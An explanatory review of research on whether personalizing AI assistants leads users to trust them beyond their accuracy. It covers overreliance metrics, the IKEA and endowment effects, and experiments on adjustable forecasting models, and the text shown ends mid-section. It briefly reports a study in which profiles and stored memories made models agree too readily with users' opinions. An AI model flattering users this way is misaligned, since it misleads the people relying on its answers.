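# Does personalizing an AI make users trust it past what its accuracy justifies?

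## What it means to trust an assistant past its accuracy

Personalization is any process that fits an AI system to one user. Users of chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini can write standing instructions, choose a name or manner, correct answers, and let the chatbot remember earlier conversations. Companies offer these features because a system with information about its user should serve that user better. Researchers who study people and automation also worry that these features may lead people to believe and follow a system more than its accuracy warrants.

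Suppose two travellers ask how long a passport must remain valid for a trip abroad, and both get the same wrong figure. One asked a stock chatbot, and the other asked an assistant that she has named, corrected and used for months. The second traveller might be less likely to doubt the answer, if months of use have made the assistant feel dependable. Or she might be more likely to doubt it, because correcting the assistant has taught her where it tends to make mistakes. Common sense supports either guess, and testing them requires distinguishing how she feels about the assistant, how accurate she believes it is, and what she does with its answer.

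### Trust, belief and action

Most of this research defines trust as an attitude. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is whether the person then follows the advice. In the paper's account, beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Similarly, the traveller who trusts her assistant may still look up the embassy's rules because being refused boarding would be expensive, while the man with the stock chatbot may doubt its advice but follow it because he is in a hurry.

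Perceived accuracy, the user's belief about how often the system is right, is narrower than trust. Researchers can ask users to estimate it as a percentage. Someone can enjoy an assistant's company, or feel that it is on their side, without thinking it makes fewer mistakes.

Overreliance means following advice that is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour and not a feeling; their example is a programmer who accepts machine-written code with a security hole in it. Underreliance is the opposite failure, rejecting advice that is right. Both are rates that an experimenter can count:

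overreliance = P(follow | advice wrong)

underreliance = P(reject | advice right)

The upright bar reads "given that". If an assistant gives 20 wrong answers and the user follows 5 of them, overreliance is 25%.

These two rates tend to vary with trust. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), medical doctors diagnosed a series of 30 patients from written symptoms. For each patient, the doctor chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's suggestion, made a final choice, learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, against 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, against 40% otherwise. These differences are correlations, because the study did not assign doctors their level of trust. The results also show that a group can err in both directions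 at once, since doctors still rejected 40% of the right diagnoses when their trust was not low.

The overreliance rate can be high even when a user follows the assistant exactly as much as they should. A user who is right 60% of the time alone, and who can't tell the good answers of an 80% accurate assistant from its bad ones, does best by following it every time. That user accepts every wrong answer and so scores 100% on overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to a related contradiction in published experiments. People working with an AI often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet most of their losses come from accepting its wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as following it too much.

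Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare that probability with what a perfectly rational person would choose given the same information. The loss from reliance is the shortfall in results that comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The rest of the shortfall, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions.

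For the traveller with the named assistant, this means that a higher rate of following wrong answers is hard to interpret on its own. If personalization made her follow both right and wrong answers more often, she could make better decisions overall, provided she had followed the assistant too little before. The clearest bad sign would be a rise in overreliance with no fall in underreliance.

### The gap between belief and accuracy

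Calibration is the match between a user's trust or reliance and the system's actual accuracy. Lee and See called it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do. The simplest way to put a number on the mismatch is to subtract fact from belief:

trust gap = perceived accuracy − actual accuracy

A positive gap means the user trusts the system too much, and a negative gap means the user trusts it too little. The following example uses invented numbers.

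| | Actual accuracy | Perceived accuracy | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic assistant | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Personalized assistant | 76% | 88% | 12 points |

Users of the generic assistant believe it is right 80% of the time, about equal to its actual accuracy of 80%. Users of the personalized assistant believe it is right 88% of the time, but its accuracy is 76%, so they overestimate it by 12 points. Over a hundred questions, they expect 12 wrong answers and get 24. Of the 12 points, 8 come from the rise in belief and 4 from the fall in accuracy. In general, the gap between belief and accuracy changes by the change in belief minus the change in accuracy, here 8 − (−4) = 12.

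A researcher would have to survey users to find the 8 points and test the model on questions with known answers to find the 4-point fall in accuracy. Such a fall is plausible. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave language models, the systems behind chatbots, factual questions with and without a stated user preference, such as a liking for concise answers. With the preference, GPT-4.1, one of the steadiest models they tried, got wrong 5% of the questions it had answered correctly without it. That figure leaves out any questions the model got right only with the preference, so the net drop in accuracy may be smaller.

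The two parts also do harm in different ways. With the same invented figures, if users of the generic assistant follow half of its 20 wrong answers, they make 10 mistakes. If users of the personalized assistant also follow half of its 24 wrong answers, they make 12 mistakes, even though their overreliance rate is the same. If their stronger belief also leads them to follow three quarters of the wrong answers, they make 18. Whether stronger belief changes what users do in this way is an empirical question, and the chain that Lee and See described has several places where it might break.

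An average can also hide overtrust on particular topics. An assistant that is right 95% of the time about recipes and 65% of the time about travel rules is right 80% of the time overall, if its user asks about both equally often. A user who expects 80% accuracy on both topics has an overall trust gap of zero but still overtrusts the assistant on travel rules by 15 points. This user lacks what Lee and See called specificity, which means that trust attaches to particular functions of a system and not just to the whole.

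People's accounts of their own trust also don't show whether that trust is well calibrated. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT's hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible. Of those who used such systems, 49% said that experiencing hallucinations had not changed their trust. That could reflect overtrust, but a well-calibrated person who had allowed for such errors from the start could equally give the same answer. Telling the two apart would require each person's estimate of ChatGPT's accuracy and its actual accuracy on the questions they ask.

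Higher trust is sometimes deserved. Paulo Condado has cerebral palsy and dysarthria, a speech disorder that makes him hard for strangers to understand. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, Condado and Lobo (2026) trained Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, further on a few hundred recordings of his voice. On 100 utterances that were new to the system, the training cut the word error rate of the larger of their two models from 30% to 12%, so its accuracy rose, roughly speaking, from about 70% to about 88%. A user who still believed the old figure would now have a trust gap of −18 points. Good calibration here requires trust to rise after personalization, and an experimenter who saw only the rise could easily mistake it for a bias.

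### Three ways to fit a system to its user

Condado did the personalizing himself, using recordings and a graphics processor. Most personalization takes less work, and the kinds differ in who does it and how.

Customization is personalization through settings the user chooses. For example, a user might tell a chatbot to go by the name Max and keep its answers short and dry.

Teaching is personalization through feedback, in which the user rewards, corrects or labels what the system does. A familiar example is an email filter that improves as its owner marks messages as spam. Condado's recognizer was also taught, since it learned from recordings he supplied along with the right words.

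Tailoring is personalization that the system does, using a profile or memory of the user. For example, an assistant tailors a recipe when it leaves out peanuts because the user mentioned an allergy in an earlier conversation.

Researchers use different terms for tailoring a system to a person. *Privacy top concern as users customize, personalize online experiences* (2010) describes work by the communication researchers S. Shyam Sundar and Sampada Marathe, who contrasted "customization", which the user drives, with "personalization", which the system drives. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "personalisation" for a system that adapts to information it has or can infer about a person.

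Each kind of personalization could cause a trust gap for a different reason. Renaming a chatbot shouldn't change its accuracy, so any extra trust in its answers is unjustified. Teaching a system can improve it, and users who teach one have some reason to think it has improved, though perhaps less reason than they feel they have. Teaching also takes effort, and people tend to overvalue what they helped to make (the IKEA effect) and what they own (the endowment effect). Tailoring takes little effort from the user, who may not even notice it. It can raise accuracy, as in the peanut example, or lower it. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models and found that profiles and stored memories made them agree too readily with users' opinions. In practice, the kinds overlap. The traveller with the named assistant has customized it and taught it,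 and it probably now tailors its answers to her as well.

### What a good experiment needs

To find out whether personalization itself makes her follow wrong answers, an experimenter would want four things.

One requirement is to assign people at random to either a personalized assistant or an ordinary one. People who name a chatbot and keep it for months quite likely liked it already, so if they trust it more, the naming may not be the cause. The comparison with an ordinary assistant is important because people may rely on an assistant without any personalization, as *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found in an experiment on everyday decisions. The paper recommends that such experiments always include an untailored version.

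The experimenter also needs questions with a known right answer, such as questions about passport rules rather than whether to forgive a brother. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a good deal of chatbot use is open-ended, which makes it unclear what would count as overreliance. They suggest judging the outcome instead, for instance whether the person reached their goal, which may take days or weeks to show. Akbulut and colleagues faced this problem when they randomly assigned 992 people to personalized or unpersonalized chatbots for five days of conversation about relationships, a subject without known right answers. To measure overreliance, they added a separate task at the end, in which some of the AI's suggested uses for a household object were impossible.

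A study can detect excess trust only if some of the advice is wrong, because blind agreement and careful agreement look the same when the assistant never errs. Since a good chatbot may make few mistakes on questions simple enough for an experiment, researchers often plant the errors or simulate the whole assistant, as Srinivasan and Thomason did for their doctors. This makes the experiments somewhat less realistic.

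The last measure is behaviour, which researchers usually test by having people answer a question, see the assistant's advice, and answer again. Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell someone who already believed the wrong passport rule from someone the assistant had misled. Checking the advice is also a behaviour, and perhaps the one that matters most to the travellers, because a glance at an official page would have caught the error. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) measured checking by recording whether 57 people who searched for health information with a chatbot clicked on its sources. Asking people whether they intend to check facts is a weaker measure. *Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization* used it in an experiment on disputed health claims, which randomly assigned 194 people to customize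 the chatbot Gemini or not, and did not observe whether they checked.

Few studies have all four. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched the literature on human decisions with AI advice and began with 729 results. Only 22 papers met their criteria, which included an objective measure of whether people relied on the AI appropriately. They excluded work without peer review, so the count is on the low side, but it covers all AI advice, personalized or not. Appropriate reliance is harder to measure when the assistant is personalized, because it can best use what it knows about someone on personal questions, which are the least likely to have an agreed answer. A quiz with an answer key gives it little to adapt to. Laboratory sessions also last only an hour or so, while the traveller has had her assistant for months.

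## Why people overvalue what they made or own

A user who has named an assistant and spent months correcting it has put work into it and probably thinks of it as hers. Psychologists and economists have studied the effects of both effort and ownership, mostly with cheap household objects. In their experiments, people paid more for things they had assembled and demanded more money to part with things they had just received. Most of these experiments didn't test whether people also believed those things worked better.

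### Boxes, paper cranes and Lego

In *The IKEA effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011) named the effect after the Swedish company whose customers assemble its furniture at home. In their first experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain black storage box or inspected a pre-assembled one. Each student then bid on the box. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at the drawn price. Since a bid determined only whether a student bought the box, students did best by bidding what it was worth to them. Builders bid 78 cents on average and the others bid 48 cents, a premium of 63%. The boxes were all alike, so the builders weren't paying more for a box that better fit their taste.

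In the next experiment, with 106 people, some participants folded a paper frog or crane and bid on it. Others bid on the same pieces without knowing who had made them, and another group bid on pieces by two experienced folders. Participants who made their own pieces bid 23 cents for them. Other people bid 5 cents for those pieces and 27 cents for the experienced folders' work.

Someone who bids 23 cents for a crane they folded may think it is good, or may know it is poor and want it anyway. To test this, the researchers had 14 more students fold cranes, bid on them, and estimate what the average student at their university would bid. They bid 19 cents and expected others to bid 21. If other students would have valued these cranes as little as the outsiders valued the earlier ones, the folders' estimate was about four times too high. That would mean they misjudged what the cranes were worth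 to others and were not just fond of them, but the sample was only 14 people.

The effect also depended on finishing the job. Another 118 students, working in pairs, received small Lego sets and bid on both their own set and their partner's:

| What the student did | Bid on own set | Bid on partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received it already built | 32 cents | 26 cents |
| Built it | 84 cents | 42 cents |
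| Built it, then took it apart | 43 cents | 29 cents |

Only the students who built a Lego set and left it assembled bid reliably more for their own. In the last experiment, some of the 39 students had to stop two steps before finishing a storage box. They bid 59 cents, while those who finished bid $1.46. This comparison is harder to interpret because an unfinished box is slightly worse to take home, even for someone who has all the parts. The Lego result is less open to this objection because people expect to take Lego apart.

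Norton and colleagues concluded that work raises value only when it succeeds. An assistant is never finished the way a box is, so it is unclear what counts as success. A user whose corrections stick may feel somewhat like the builders who finished their boxes, while one who has to repeat the same correction every week may be closer to the students who stopped two steps short.

### Mugs

People can value a thing more because they own it, even if they did no work to make it. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to every other student in a class of 44 and let the students trade. The university bookstore sold the mugs for $6. Chance decided who got a mug, so about half of the students who liked the mugs most should have started without one, and about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. Only one to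 four did in each of the four rounds of trading. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75.

The same students had just traded tokens redeemable for a fixed sum of cash. They made 33 trades over three rounds, the number economic theory predicted. Confusion about the rules or a habit of haggling would have disrupted the token market too, so neither explains why so few mugs sold.

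Kahneman and colleagues attribute the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Selling the mug is a loss for its owner, while going without it is only a missed gain for anyone else. To test this explanation with 77 students, they added a group of choosers, who had no mug and decided, at each price, whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Choosers and sellers faced the same options because both would go home with either a mug or cash. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. Choosers were much closer to buyers than to sellers, so most of the gap came from reluctance to give the mug up.

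Suppose that gaining a mug is worth *v* dollars, and that losing one hurts λ times as much as gaining one pleases. Then:

chooser's price = *v*

seller's price = λ*v*

With these medians, λ is 7.12 / 3.12, or about 2.3.

This account doesn't require anyone to be wrong about the mug. A seller who wants $7.12 may know its size and quality as well as a chooser who would settle for $3.12. Kahneman and colleagues interpret the gap as a real difference in preferences, not a mistake.

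For this reason, the endowment effect gives little reason to predict that people will overestimate an assistant they regard as theirs. It does suggest that they will be reluctant to replace it. In an invented example, a user knows that her assistant is right 76% of the time and a rival 80%, but she keeps her own. Her trust gap is zero, yet she gets four more wrong answers per hundred questions than she would with the rival. An experiment that measured only perceived accuracy would not detect these extra errors.

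### Feeling that something is yours

People can feel that they own things that belong to someone else, such as a borrowed bicycle or a regular seat in the library. Because of this feeling, called psychological ownership, the mug experiments may still apply to ChatGPT, which its users do not legally own. Reb and Connolly (2007), in *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect*, summarize an influential model by Pierce, Kostova and Dirks, in which the feeling can arise in three ways: controlling a thing, coming to know it well, and investing oneself in it.

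Someone who personalizes a chatbot can develop a feeling of ownership in all three ways. She controls some of how it answers through its settings, learns its habits over months of use, and puts something of herself into it through her corrections and standing instructions. Customization and teaching therefore seem more likely than tailoring by the system to produce this feeling.

Reb and Connolly separated the feeling of ownership from legal ownership. Of 99 students in Singapore, about half had a chocolate bar on their desk during an unrelated half-hour task, and the rest saw one only afterwards. Some students in each group were then told that they owned a bar and could exchange it for money, and the others that they could choose between a bar and money. Having the bar on the desk raised the average value students put on it from 1.35 to 1.72 Singapore dollars. Legal ownership made no reliable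 difference (1.60 against 1.47).

This first experiment gave possession more time to have an effect than ownership, because students held the bar for much longer than they knew they owned it. A second experiment, with 96 students and university mugs, shortened both periods to a minute or two. Possession again raised the price, from $3.00 to $3.84, and ownership again had no reliable effect.

In both experiments, students who had the object in front of them also reported feeling more strongly that it was theirs. With the chocolate bar, the average rating rose from 2.6 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale. This feeling statistically accounted for the effect of possession on price. However, students rated the feeling after setting a price, so setting a high price could have made them feel more like owners.

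### Why work adds value

Researchers disagree about why building something makes people value it. One explanation, effort justification, is that people raise their opinion of something to make sense of the effort they put into it. In the classic experiment, Aronson and Mills (1959) put women through a mild or severe initiation before they joined a discussion group. The women given the severe initiation rated the group more highly, although the discussion was equally dull for everyone.

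*Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* (Mochon, Norton and Ariely, 2012) argues instead that people value what they make because it shows them they are competent. People who built a Lego car bid $1.20 for it, while people who received it already built bid $0.57. The builders were prouder of the car and keener to show it off, and these feelings statistically accounted for their higher bids. Builders were also in a better mood, but mood did not account for the bids. In another experiment, some students first wrote about their most important personal value, an exercise meant to satisfy the need to think well of oneself. Building a storage box then raised the price they put on it by less than it did for other students, although this difference was only marginally significant.

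Ownership is the other main possible explanation. Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, replicated the effect and concluded that psychological ownership helps cause it. Norton and colleagues had doubted this because students who built their Lego and then took it apart handled it for longer than students who only built theirs, but bid less for it.

In *When and how does labour lead to love?*, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood tested the roles of effort and ownership by having young children decorate foam monsters at a science museum. Five- and six-year-olds valued the monster they had made above an identical one, while three- and four-year-olds showed no clear preference. Attaching ten pieces instead of five made no reliable difference to the older children's valuations. This counts against effort justification, although decorating a monster may be too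 enjoyable to count as effort. The effect also held when children were told that their monster would stay on the museum wall.

Marsh and colleagues take this last result as evidence against ownership as the explanation. They accept that a child may still have felt that the monster was hers, but argue that losing possession and control of it should have weakened that feeling, and with it the effect. Their result is hard to interpret because the Singapore experiments suggest that what people legally own can differ from what they feel is theirs. Marsh and colleagues changed whether children could keep the monster but did not measure how much it felt like theirs.

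### How large the effect is

In her dissertation, *When labor leads to persuasion*, Pelled (2023) combined the available experiments. Across 45 studies, people who had put work into a product valued it 0.57 standard deviations more than the comparison group did, which is usually considered a medium-sized effect. The results varied a lot between studies.

The true figure is probably smaller. Journals are less likely to publish experiments that find nothing, and several tests suggested that weak results were missing from this literature. One of these tests, trim-and-fill, uses the asymmetry in published results to estimate what the average would be if the missing results were included. It lowered the estimate to 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.51. The IKEA effect therefore seems real, but smaller than the early experiments suggest.

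Pelled also found that effort raised value more in studies where it also raised felt ownership more, though this is a correlation across only 13 studies. She therefore suggested that effort may matter mainly because it makes people feel like owners, which would make the IKEA effect a form of the endowment effect.

Most of the classic objects are things one can hold, and an assistant is not. Pelled's breakdown gives a mixed picture:

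| | Customized | Not customized |
|---|---|---|
| Physical product | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Digital product | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The estimate for digital products that people built without customizing is so uncertain that it could be zero, while customized digital products, the group most like a personalized chatbot, show a clear effect. But someone who chooses her own design may get a product that suits her better, and paying more for that is not a bias. The evidence from software also supports the theory less than the average does. In a 2017 experiment by Fink and Geldman, which Pelled describes, people who built a mobile app were willing to pay no more for it than people who hadn't built it, and having to design it themselves lowered what they would pay.

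### Who owns what a chatbot writes?

With generative AI, a user can feel ownership of the assistant or of what it produces. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, studied the second. They asked 31 people to produce short stories of 150 to 200 words, either alone or by writing a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of OpenAI's earlier models. The prompt had to contain at least 3, 50 or 150 words. Each person worked under all four conditions and rated how far each story felt like theirs, on a scale from 1 to 7:

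| How the person wrote the story | Felt ownership |
|---|---|
| Prompt of at least 3 words | 1.8 |
| Prompt of at least 50 words | 3.9 |
| Prompt of at least 150 words | 4.6 |
| Alone | 6.3 |

In a second experiment, with 34 new people, prompts of at least 175 or 200 words did not produce a stronger sense of ownership than prompts of 150. Ownership ratings levelled off at about 4.6, well below the 6.2 that people reported for stories they wrote alone.

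Effort can't be the whole explanation. In the first experiment, people found writing a 150-word prompt about as mentally demanding as writing the story themselves, but felt that the resulting story was much less theirs. Control may explain part of the difference. Longer prompts contained more of the plot, and the finished stories resembled them more closely. People felt more like authors when more of the story had come from them, so to that extent the feeling was accurate.

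Feeling like an author is also different from claiming to be one. Joshi and Vogel describe an earlier experiment by Draxler and colleagues in which people chose or edited AI-written postcards. The participants did not feel that the text was theirs, but they did not list the AI as an author.

Joshi and Vogel's two ownership experiments make it plausible that working on a prompt makes people feel attached to the output. But neither experiment measured whether people thought the stories were better, and a story has no right answer for a writer to be wrong about. Someone who feels that a report is her own might check it less because its claims feel familiar, or more because her name is on it.

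### From paying more to believing more

People can pay more for a box they built without believing that it holds more. The IKEA effect therefore leads to overtrust only if working on something, or feeling that they own it, also raises people's estimate of how well it performs by more than its performance has improved.

There are some reasons to expect this. The students who folded cranes seem to have misjudged what others would pay, which suggests that their opinion of the cranes had changed along with their attachment. People also use effort as a clue to quality, a habit psychologists call the effort heuristic. A user who has corrected an assistant for months may infer that it is good by now.

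Research on self-persuasion links making and believing more directly. In experiments by Janis and King in the 1950s, which Pelled reviews, people who improvised a speech for a position moved further towards it than people who listened to someone else's speech. A later study found that even experienced debaters became more confident in a side assigned to them at random. In both cases, though, the speakers had to think of arguments, whereas a user who names a chatbot doesn't have to think of any arguments for what it says. The parallel is closer when a user puts her own opinions into a long prompt and gets them back in better prose.

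Pelled asked whether people who assemble a persuasive text come to agree with it. She also distinguished value from belief, expecting that it would be easier to make people value their own work than to change their attitudes. A change in attitude also differs from a judgment of accuracy, since a person can come to favor an opinion without thinking that its source is usually right.

Personalizing an assistant could also make users trust it less, because correcting it shows them its mistakes.

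Bids cannot show whether people trust what they made or own too much, because a bid reflects both what people think of a thing and how much they want to keep it. The classic experiments also used objects such as paper cranes, which are poorly suited to the question because they cannot be right or wrong. Researchers have come closer to testing it with an AI that people taught to play Tetris, whose performance has a score, and with shopping agents, whose advice people can follow or ignore.

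## Forecasting models that users could adjust

Researchers can measure how wrong a forecast is, so forecasting experiments can show whether giving people a little control over a model makes them follow it more, and whether their forecasts get better or worse as a result. The models are simple statistical formulas, far less capable than a chatbot, but they usually predict better than the people who use them.

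### Seeing a model make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it outperforms the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* and traced it partly to seeing the algorithm make mistakes. They suggest that many drivers would forgive themselves for choosing a slow route but lose confidence in a GPS that made the same error.

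In their first experiment, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They predicted how well past applicants had done compared with their classmates, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. Most participants first went through 15 practice cases that showed them the model's accuracy, their own, or both. The rest had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants.

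People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even though it was the better choice in all five of the paper's experiments. Human forecasters made errors 15–29% larger than the model's when predicting students' success, and 90–97% larger when ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Of the participants who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

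Seeing the model perform also lowered people's confidence in it. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who skipped the practice and 2.49 among those who saw only the model's results. Seeing their own mistakes did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves. Confidence does not fully explain the choices, because most people who had seen the model perform still bet on the human forecasts, even though they were about equally confident in both.

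If people react to chatbots as they did to this model, months of correcting an assistant could make them rely on it too little. Personalization would then have to offset that effect before it caused any overreliance.

However, algorithm aversion is not universal. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. Even in the 2015 experiments, most people who had no information about the model's performance chose the model. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the public and people at the US Military Academy on identifying aircraft. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

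### A small amount of control

If people avoid a model because they can't correct its errors, they might be more willing to use it if they could correct some of them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this idea in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile scores of 20 real high-school students on a math test, using nine facts about each student. The researchers told participants that a model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned $5 if their own average error was within 5 percentiles. The payment fell by $1 for each additional 5 percentiles of error, and participants whose average error exceeded 25 earned nothing.

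Before starting, most participants had to choose between using their own forecasts for all 20 students and using the model's. What they could do to the model's forecasts, if they chose them, depended on their group. A second experiment offered the same choice to 816 people online, with smaller bonuses and tighter limits. The table shows how many people in each group chose the model:

| Permitted change to the model's forecasts | First experiment | Second experiment |
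|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | – | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | – | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Any change, but to only 10 of the 20 | 73% | – |

In both experiments, the groups that could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more than the group that could not. People in that group were no worse at forecasting on their own, but fewer of them used the model.

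Another group in the first experiment did not have to choose, but saw every forecast by the model and could use it as much or as little as they liked. They moved the forecasts by 8.2 percentiles on average, while people who chose the model and could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 4.7. Free use also prevented the largest average errors, as nobody in this group had one above 28 percentiles.

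Cutting the permitted change from 10 percentiles to 2 made no detectable difference to how many people chose the model. People used only about half of the change they were allowed, moving forecasts by an average of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles under the three limits. The experiments did not test limits below 2, though other researchers have studied feed controls that do nothing.

Preferring an adjustable model can be sensible, because someone who expects it to misjudge a few students can correct those forecasts and leave the others alone. But a change of 2 percentiles can reduce any error by at most 2 percentiles, and the model's errors averaged 17.5 percentiles. A benefit this small does not easily explain a rise in use from 47% to 68%. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but are not very sensitive to how much they get.

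People were also more likely to choose another person's forecasts when they could adjust them by 5 percentiles. The share who chose them rose from 21% to 41%, compared with a rise from 46% to 69% for the algorithm's forecasts. This suggests that the appeal of control has little to do with machines in particular. Psychological ownership may play a part, since control can make people feel that something is theirs, but the experiments did not measure whether people felt that way about the forecasts.

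### More use without more belief

After the first two experiments, participants rated their confidence in the model and estimated its average error. Neither measure differed notably between the groups, so being able to adjust the model raised reliance by more than 20 percentage points without clearly changing perceived accuracy. But participants had read that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles, which made their beliefs less likely to differ.

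In a third experiment, with 818 people online, researchers examined what happens after people use an adjustable model and see its errors. For ten forecasts, they assigned participants to accept the model's answers, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. Participants then learned how far off their forecasts had been and chose a method for ten more.

Participants who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, whether or not their adjustments were limited. They also came to have more confidence in the model relative to themselves, and to estimate its error as lower relative to their own. In the next round, 30% of them chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of those who had been unable to adjust it.

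This result suggests that control raises perceived accuracy, but a difference in feedback could also explain it. In the first round, people who could adjust the model's forecasts saw how their adjusted forecasts turned out, which may have lowered their opinion of their own ability. People who had to accept the model's answers made no forecasts themselves, so they received no such feedback. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have contributed to the result.

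In the second round, average errors depended heavily on the method people chose:

| Method chosen | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.9 |

The difference between the last two is too small to be reliable. Since people picked their own method, the other differences could partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. It is fairer to compare everyone offered limited adjustment with everyone offered free adjustment instead. The groups offered limited adjustment made smaller errors because their forecasts stayed closer to the model's.

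### When the model is worse than its user

A nearly empty form of control made people much more willing to use an imperfect model, and they benefited because the model was better than their own judgment. If it had been worse, the same change in behaviour would have hurt them. Ignoring any adjustments people make, the effect on a group's average error is:

change in average error = rise in share using the model × (model's error − user's error)

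Suppose that people working alone miss by 25 percentiles on average, and that a little control raises the share who use a model from 50% to 70%. With these invented figures, the result depends on the model:

| | Average error when 50% use it | Average error when 70% use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model misses by 18 | 21.5 | 20.1 |
| Model misses by 32 | 28.5 | 29.9 |

The better model lowers the group's average error by 1.4 percentiles, and the worse model raises it by the same amount. An experimenter who recorded only how many people used the model would see a 20-point rise in both cases.

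The example assumes that control would make a bad model as attractive as a good one, but Dietvorst and colleagues warn that people may reject models much less accurate than the ones in their experiments. However, the researchers told participants the model's average error. Chatbot users rarely have such a figure, especially for the particular kind of question they are asking.

Letting users adjust advice can also do harm when the advice is fairly good. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave the same math-score task to 292 people, mostly students in Zurich. Participants chose between recommendations from an algorithm and another person. The researchers selected almost identical recommendations and told participants that the two sources were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendations unchanged, while the other could adjust them freely.

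People chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they could not adjust it, and being able to adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points. The two sources were equally good, so choosing the algorithm more often could not improve anyone's results. The adjustments made results slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Yet people who could adjust the algorithm were more confident in the predictions they submitted, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41 for those who could not.

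People also adjusted the worst recommendations less often than the others, and by smaller amounts. They changed 60% of the recommendations that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest. When they did make changes, they moved the worst recommendations by 9.6 percentiles and the rest by 11.3. Participants received no feedback during the task and had no information that the algorithm lacked, so they had little to help them recognize its worst mistakes. A user who knows something about her own situation that her assistant doesn't might do better.

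### Control over the answer and control over the model

Changing a forecast is more like editing a chatbot's reply than personalizing the chatbot, because the model treats the next student exactly as it did before, whereas corrective feedback can change the system itself. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of control in a study that also began as a replication. Outcome control lets users influence how a model's predictions enter the final decision, for example by adjusting them. Process control lets users influence how the model is built, for example by helping decide which learning algorithm to train or which inputs it uses.

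The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. They only partly confirmed the earlier finding that outcome control reduces algorithm aversion, and noted that such results are hard to reproduce. Letting people choose the training algorithm made them more willing to use the model, but letting them change its inputs did not. Combining outcome and process control reduced aversion no more than either did alone.

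Choosing the algorithm and choosing the inputs both let people help make the model, but only one of them worked. If people generally liked what they had helped make, both should have. By analogy, picking which model a chatbot runs on might affect a user's reliance differently from telling it which facts to consider, though the experiment did not involve chatbots.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports earlier research in which letting forecasters select a model increased their satisfaction and reduced their later adjustments. They did not always find the best model, but they were often good at avoiding the worst ones, so some of their extra reliance on the model may be justified.

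### Explaining the model instead

People might want to adjust a model because they do not understand how it reaches its answers, in which case explaining it could be an alternative to giving them control. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Participants learned that the model's predictions were off by 80 bicycles on average, and they could earn up to £5 for accuracy.

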